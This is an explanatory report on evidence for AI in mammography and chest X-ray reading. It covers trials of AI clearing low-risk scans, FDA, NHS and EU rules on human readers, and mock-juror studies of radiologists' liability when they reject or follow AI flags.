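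All this evidence comes from one country and one product, Transpara version 1.7.0, as Hall (2026) notes in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*. Larsen and colleagues found that a newer version of Transpara gave lower scores to some cancers, so an upgrade could change which women get two readers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) that the trial used one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. He adds that it did not record race or ethnicity, or assess costs or long-term outcomes.

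Other screening programmes also differ from the one in MASAI. The UK screens women every three years, which leaves more time for a missed cancer to cause symptoms than MASAI's two years of follow-up. Readers in Aberdeen recalled 4.5% of women, compared with 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it in the interim MASAI analysis. Ciurescu and colleagues therefore want a randomised trial in a second health system.

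Denmark's Capital Region uses AI in routine screening. Reading workload has fallen by 33.5% and recalls by 20.5%, while radiologists find about one more cancer per 1,000 women. These figures compare results before and after AI was introduced, so other changes over the same period may have contributed.

### AI clearing mammograms that nobody reads

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the AI had tagged normal, compared with 30 seconds on one with no tag or alert. The AI viewer also offered a list of only the examinations tagged normal, so that radiologists could read them one after another. These mammograms are probably easier to read anyway, but radiologists may also have hurried because of the tag.

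In PRAIM, the software tagged 262,055 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in 45 of the women examined, or about one in 5,800. These were 1.6% of all the cancers found in the study. Two radiologists read every examination, so there were about 11,600 readings for each cancer found. At the average of 39 seconds that PRAIM measured for such readings, this comes to about 126 hours. The radiologists recalled 3,067 of the women, which resulted in 67 false alarms for each cancer found.

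In GEMINI, senior readers reviewing AI flags spent at most five hours per extra cancer found. The programmes and products differ, but the gap is so large that a service short of readers could probably find more cancers by moving time from AI-cleared mammograms to AI flags. The PRAIM figures exclude interval cancers that the software tagged as normal, but including them would not strengthen the case for human reading, because radiologists had also read those mammograms and missed the cancers.

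Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if radiologists had not read the examinations that AI tagged as normal. Compared with standard screening, reading would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher, slightly below the 17.6% gain when radiologists read everything. The gain comes from AI alerts on suspicious mammograms, so a programme that only stopped reading low-risk examinations would miss a few cancers without detecting any additional ones.

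In a trial in Córdoba, Spain, Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested such an arrangement prospectively, applying two strategies in parallel to 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. In one, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other, examinations that AI classed as low risk counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The product was again Transpara, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page by its maker, ScreenPoint Medical.

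| | Standard double reading | AI clears low-risk examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Change in recall rate | | +14.8% |
| Change in radiologists' workload | | −63.6% |

Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI strategy found more cancers even though radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. But it failed the trial's test for recalls because the recall rate could have risen by more than the researchers had agreed to accept. The share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same. The extra cancers and extra recalls came from standard mammograms. With tomosynthesis, the layered form of mammography, the detection and recall rates changed little, although radiologists' reading fell by a similar amount.

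One possible reason for the extra recalls is that cancer is nearly three times as common in the examinations radiologists read after AI has removed two-thirds of the total. This may have made radiologists more likely to call an image suspicious, as in the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. AI marks on the remaining examinations could have had the same effect.

The net gain of about 30 cancers is the number that only the AI strategy found minus any that only standard reading found, so it does not show how many women with cancer the software wrongly cleared. Standard reading could still catch those cancers in the trial, but it would not be there as a backup in routine use.

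A Norwegian study suggests how misses might increase as AI clears more examinations. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes how Moshina and colleagues tested a commercial product on 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations the software rated high risk, human reading would have fallen by about 70%, and the programme would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. That share is larger than in PRAIM, though differences in software and image type may partly explain why.

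Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed the literature up to 2025 and concluded that nobody had produced the evidence needed to let AI replace the radiologist. The Córdoba trial has since strengthened the case for letting AI clear low-risk mammograms, but a randomised trial that counts interval cancers, as MASAI did, would be a much better test.

### AI clearing normal chest X-rays

A hospital that let AI clear chest X-rays would probably have more misses among the cleared images than in breast screening, where disease is less common. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review, reports that software cleared an average of 42% of X-rays. In a study of more than half a million X-rays, the figure was 55%. The software's average sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97.8% (confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%).

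Suppose 3,000 of a hospital's 10,000 chest X-rays are abnormal and the software clears 5,500. At the average sensitivity, 66 of the cleared X-rays would be abnormal, or one in 83. Across the confidence interval, the number could range from 27 to 156. A radiologist who reread the cleared X-rays would find abnormalities far more often than a reader of AI-cleared mammograms finds cancer, though many of the abnormalities might be old scars or other findings that need no treatment.

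In the review, radiologists' own sensitivity ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease. The figures for radiologists and the software come from different sets of X-rays, so they do not show that the software is better. But at these rates, a radiologist would not find all 66. To decide whether the rereading was worthwhile, the hospital would need to know how many of the misses were dangerous, such as early lung cancers, and how many of those its radiologists would catch.

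Findings missed on chest X-rays are also harder to discover later than those missed in breast screening, because most chest X-ray patients aren't routinely scanned again.

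## What law and regulators require of the human reader

US federal rules require a doctor to interpret every mammogram, so a US clinic could not let software clear two-thirds of them, as the Córdoba trial did, however accurate the software was. Rules like this set a minimum amount of human reading, which a hospital must meet even where the review rule's calculations show that the reading isn't worth its cost.

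### What the FDA leaves to the radiologist

The FDA sorts image-reading software by intended use, meaning what the manufacturer sells it to do. The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of the federal regulations, defines software for triage, detection, diagnosis, and combined detection and diagnosis. The definition for diagnosis alone is in *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

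| Category | What the software does | What it leaves to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to a scan that may be urgent, without marking a location | The usual full reading of every scan, flagged or not |
| Detection | Marks places that may be abnormal | Review of the scan and the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis | Describes how suspicious an identified lesion is | Decisions about diagnosis and treatment |
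| Detection and diagnosis | Finds, marks and describes abnormalities | A complete review, using the rest of the image and the patient's history |

Software that cleared scans without a radiologist would fit none of the four definitions. Report-drafting software, which has no FDA clearance yet, also does more than any of them describes. Even triage software, as defined, does not remove a scan from the radiologist's queue. But the definitions set no minimum reading time and provide no way to check that a radiologist searched the unmarked parts of a scan.

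The category also determines what the manufacturer has to prove. For detection or diagnosis, it must show that readers perform better with the software than without it. For triage, it must show that the software gets urgent scans to a clinician effectively, for example by shortening the wait. A hospital that treats a triage alert as a safety net for missed bleeds relies on a benefit the manufacturer did not have to prove. In every category, the label must describe when the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor, so the label is an obvious place to start when training radiologists.

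### Why the FDA refused to rely on radiologists

In a petition dated October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes one of the report-drafting models, asked the FDA to exempt some software in all four categories from premarket review. It proposed that manufacturers could instead assess a product's risks themselves and plan how to monitor it after sale. The FDA received more than 45 comments, most of them opposed, and refused the request on 1 April 2026.

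One of the petition's arguments was that radiologists would readily notice any change that made the software less safe, either from the images or through routine testing. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the FDA's answer that a wrong reading may not be discovered until after it has led to a wrong diagnosis, and that in breast screening a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. The agency in effect declined to treat the radiologist's review as a substitute for testing the software, which is consistent with the experiments in which radiologists accepted many wrong readings.

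The FDA also doubted that a company's record with one product is much evidence about its next. It had reviewed several years of clearances for one type of software and found that every application was initially put on hold, partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those manufacturers already had a similar product on the market.

Manufacturers can update software without a fresh review each time under a predetermined change control plan, in which they agree with the FDA in advance which changes they may make and how they will test them. An order from the FDA (2026), published on 17 June, classified a type of machine-learning software that takes measurements from images and comes with such a plan. The order does not change the radiologist's role in the four categories.

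### Who may read a mammogram

The rules for human readers are most specific in breast screening, and they differ between countries. The US rules are in eCFR's *Quality standards*. England's are in *Breast screening*, the NHS programme's guidance on image reading, updated in March 2024.

| | United States | NHS screening in England |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read | Licensed doctors with training in mammography | Trained readers, including radiographers |
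| Readers for each mammogram | At least one, whom the report must name | Two |
| Minimum experience | 960 examinations every two years | 5,000 cases a year, at least 4,000 of them from screening |

The US rule sets qualifications for doctors who interpret mammograms and does not mention AI. A new reader needs 60 hours of education in mammography and must normally have read 240 examinations under supervision in the previous six months. Software cannot be the interpreting physician because it cannot hold a medical licence, but a doctor may use it, and only one doctor has to read each examination. A US clinic that adds AI therefore does as much human reading as before. An English service uses two readers and would have to drop one of them to save much time.

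The English rule guarantees two readers, but their opinions may not be independent. Services can choose whether to hide the first reader's opinion from the second, and paperwork sometimes reveals it even when they hide it. The guidance cites evidence that hiding it raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. According to the guidance, arbitrators cannot increase sensitivity, only reduce unnecessary recalls. That would still be true if software replaced the second reader. The London arbitrators overruled correct AI flags, which shows how much of the software's extra sensitivity could be lost at arbitration.

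Readers could fall below the minimum number of cases if AI took over some of the reading. In GEMINI's most cautious simulation, human readings fell by 37%. A reader who now assesses 6,000 screening cases a year would assess about 3,800, which is below the English minimum. A service would need to employ fewer readers, or the programme would have to lower the minimum and accept less practised readers.

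For now, the two-reader rule still applies outside research. Clarisse de Vries, who led the GEMINI study, says in Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* that the UK National Screening Committee, which advises on changes to screening, does not recommend AI in the NHS breast programme. *Interim guidance on incorporating artificial intelligence into the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2021), since withdrawn and replaced by a position statement, says the committee wanted tests on ordinary UK screening populations, comparing a fixed algorithm with double reading plus arbitration. For software that would interact with readers, the guidance suggested randomised trials, because people behave differently in tests and accuracy on a test set was therefore unlikely to be enough.

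EDITH, a UK trial that received ethical approval in November 2025, is of this kind. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, it will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres and will randomise clinic days instead of individual women. The researchers will also compare the cost of two human readers with that of using AI as the second reader or for triage. Women who opt out before or at their appointment will still have two human readers and no AI, according to a leaflet from the University of Warwick (2026).

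### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the software more than the number of readers. It treats radiology software as high risk if it is a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias. These provisions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act with that year's changes marked.

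Naming automation bias in law does not prevent it. A manufacturer could add an on-screen warning about it, but clinicians in earlier research followed wrong AI advice despite a warning. Article 14 also does not require a person to read every scan, so it would not by itself stop a programme from letting software clear low-risk mammograms.

The duty does not yet apply to radiology software. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. For stand-alone systems, such as those that employers use to select staff, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices according to the National Law Review, they apply from 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must still meet the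 EU's existing medical device rules.

### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

Radiologists also risk being sued. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases over 30 years, in which 71.3% of claims in radiology involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. Payments in radiology cases since 2010 averaged about $344,000. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress, affecting over 52% of them.

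Michael Bernstein, whose team tested radiologists with made-up AI results, has also studied how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagreed with AI. In an experiment his group published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered an invented case in which a patient with a suspected stroke had a CT scan. The software flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist missed it. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury (AJMC, 2026).

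The two versions of the case differed only in how the radiologist had read the scan. Nearly 75% of jurors found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read it once, after seeing the AI result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. If the groups were the same size, the margin of error on this difference is about 11 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the increase from 53% to nearly 75% is about 40%.

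The radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so jurors were responding to the radiologist's effort rather than the result. Bernstein told AJMC that a second reading would probably take longer but reduce liability when the radiologist still misses the disease. The legal case for reading the scan before seeing the AI's result is clearer than the medical one, since experiments have not shown that this order reliably makes radiologists more accurate. To use this order as a defence, a radiologist would need a record of their first opinion, but that record would count against a radiologist who had seen the bleed and then changed their mind because of the AI's result.

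An earlier experiment by the group, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, varied what the software had found. In it, 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share who held the radiologist liable for the bleed. Most of the figures come from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by AZmed, which sells radiology software. The last comes from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

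| | Jurors did not know the AI's error rate | Jurors knew the AI's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% | 48.8% |
| AI missed the bleed too | 50.0% | about 33% |

For the missed cancer, the share was 78.7% if the software had flagged the cancer and 63.5% if it had not. The radiologist's mistake was the same in both cases, so rejecting the AI's flag made a radiologist who already looked at fault look worse.

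The error rate in the top row was a false discovery rate of 50%, so half of the software's flags were wrong. Jurors who knew this could see why a careful radiologist might reject one. In screening, the rate is often much higher (92% in the earlier example with 1% prevalence). A hospital that measures this rate on its own patients could use it to guide its radiologists and to defend them. However, the experiment did not test how jurors would respond to a rate that high, and they might ask why the hospital used the software at all.

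### Pressure to agree and pressure to decide

These results give radiologists a reason to accept AI flags that they believe are wrong. Both experiments by Bernstein's group concerned missed disease, which can leave a patient badly injured. A healthy patient sent for an unnecessary follow-up scan has much less reason to sue. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues already felt obliged to follow up doubtful AI marks for legal reasons. Radiologists who are afraid to overrule a flag correct a smaller share of the AI's errors, so the hospital pays for a review that removes fewer false alarms.

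Jurors were less likely to hold the radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the bleed, which slightly weakens the legal incentive to search an unflagged scan. But half still held the radiologist liable, so agreeing with the AI is a poor defence.

The radiologist remains responsible for the report. The FDA's definitions leave the decision to the clinician, and a US mammography report must carry a doctor's name. Brady and colleagues note that when care falls below an acceptable standard, liability may extend to the software's developer and the hospital as well as the clinician. Radiologists disagree about how to divide this liability. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

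Brian Sheppard, a law professor at Seton Hall University and a co-author of the 2026 juror study, told AJMC (2026) that he suspects manufacturers will be "in a better position to immunize themselves from liability". If he is right, a radiologist who copies a wrong AI reading will have to answer for it largely alone. That is a good reason to check the reading, but the radiologist has no more time to do so and still faces extra risk for rejecting a flag that turns out to be correct.

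Experiments with mock jurors give only an uncertain estimate of how large these risks are. Participants in the earlier experiment received fewer details than jurors in a real case (2 Minute Medicine, 2025). Real jurors also have to reach a verdict together, and they hear expert witnesses from both sides, who could explain that the bleed was faint or that the software raised false alarms every day. The experiments are better evidence that rejecting a flag counts against a radiologist than of how often such a radiologist would lose in court.

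In some legal systems, court-appointed experts rather than lay jurors determine liability. Such experts may know how often AI flags are false, which mock jurors learned only when the researchers told them. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a US experiment, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 adults about doctors who had accepted or rejected AI advice on treatment. The patient was harmed in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, summarise the US evidence as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI recommendations. Their own randomised trial studied the question in legal systems that use court-appointed experts.
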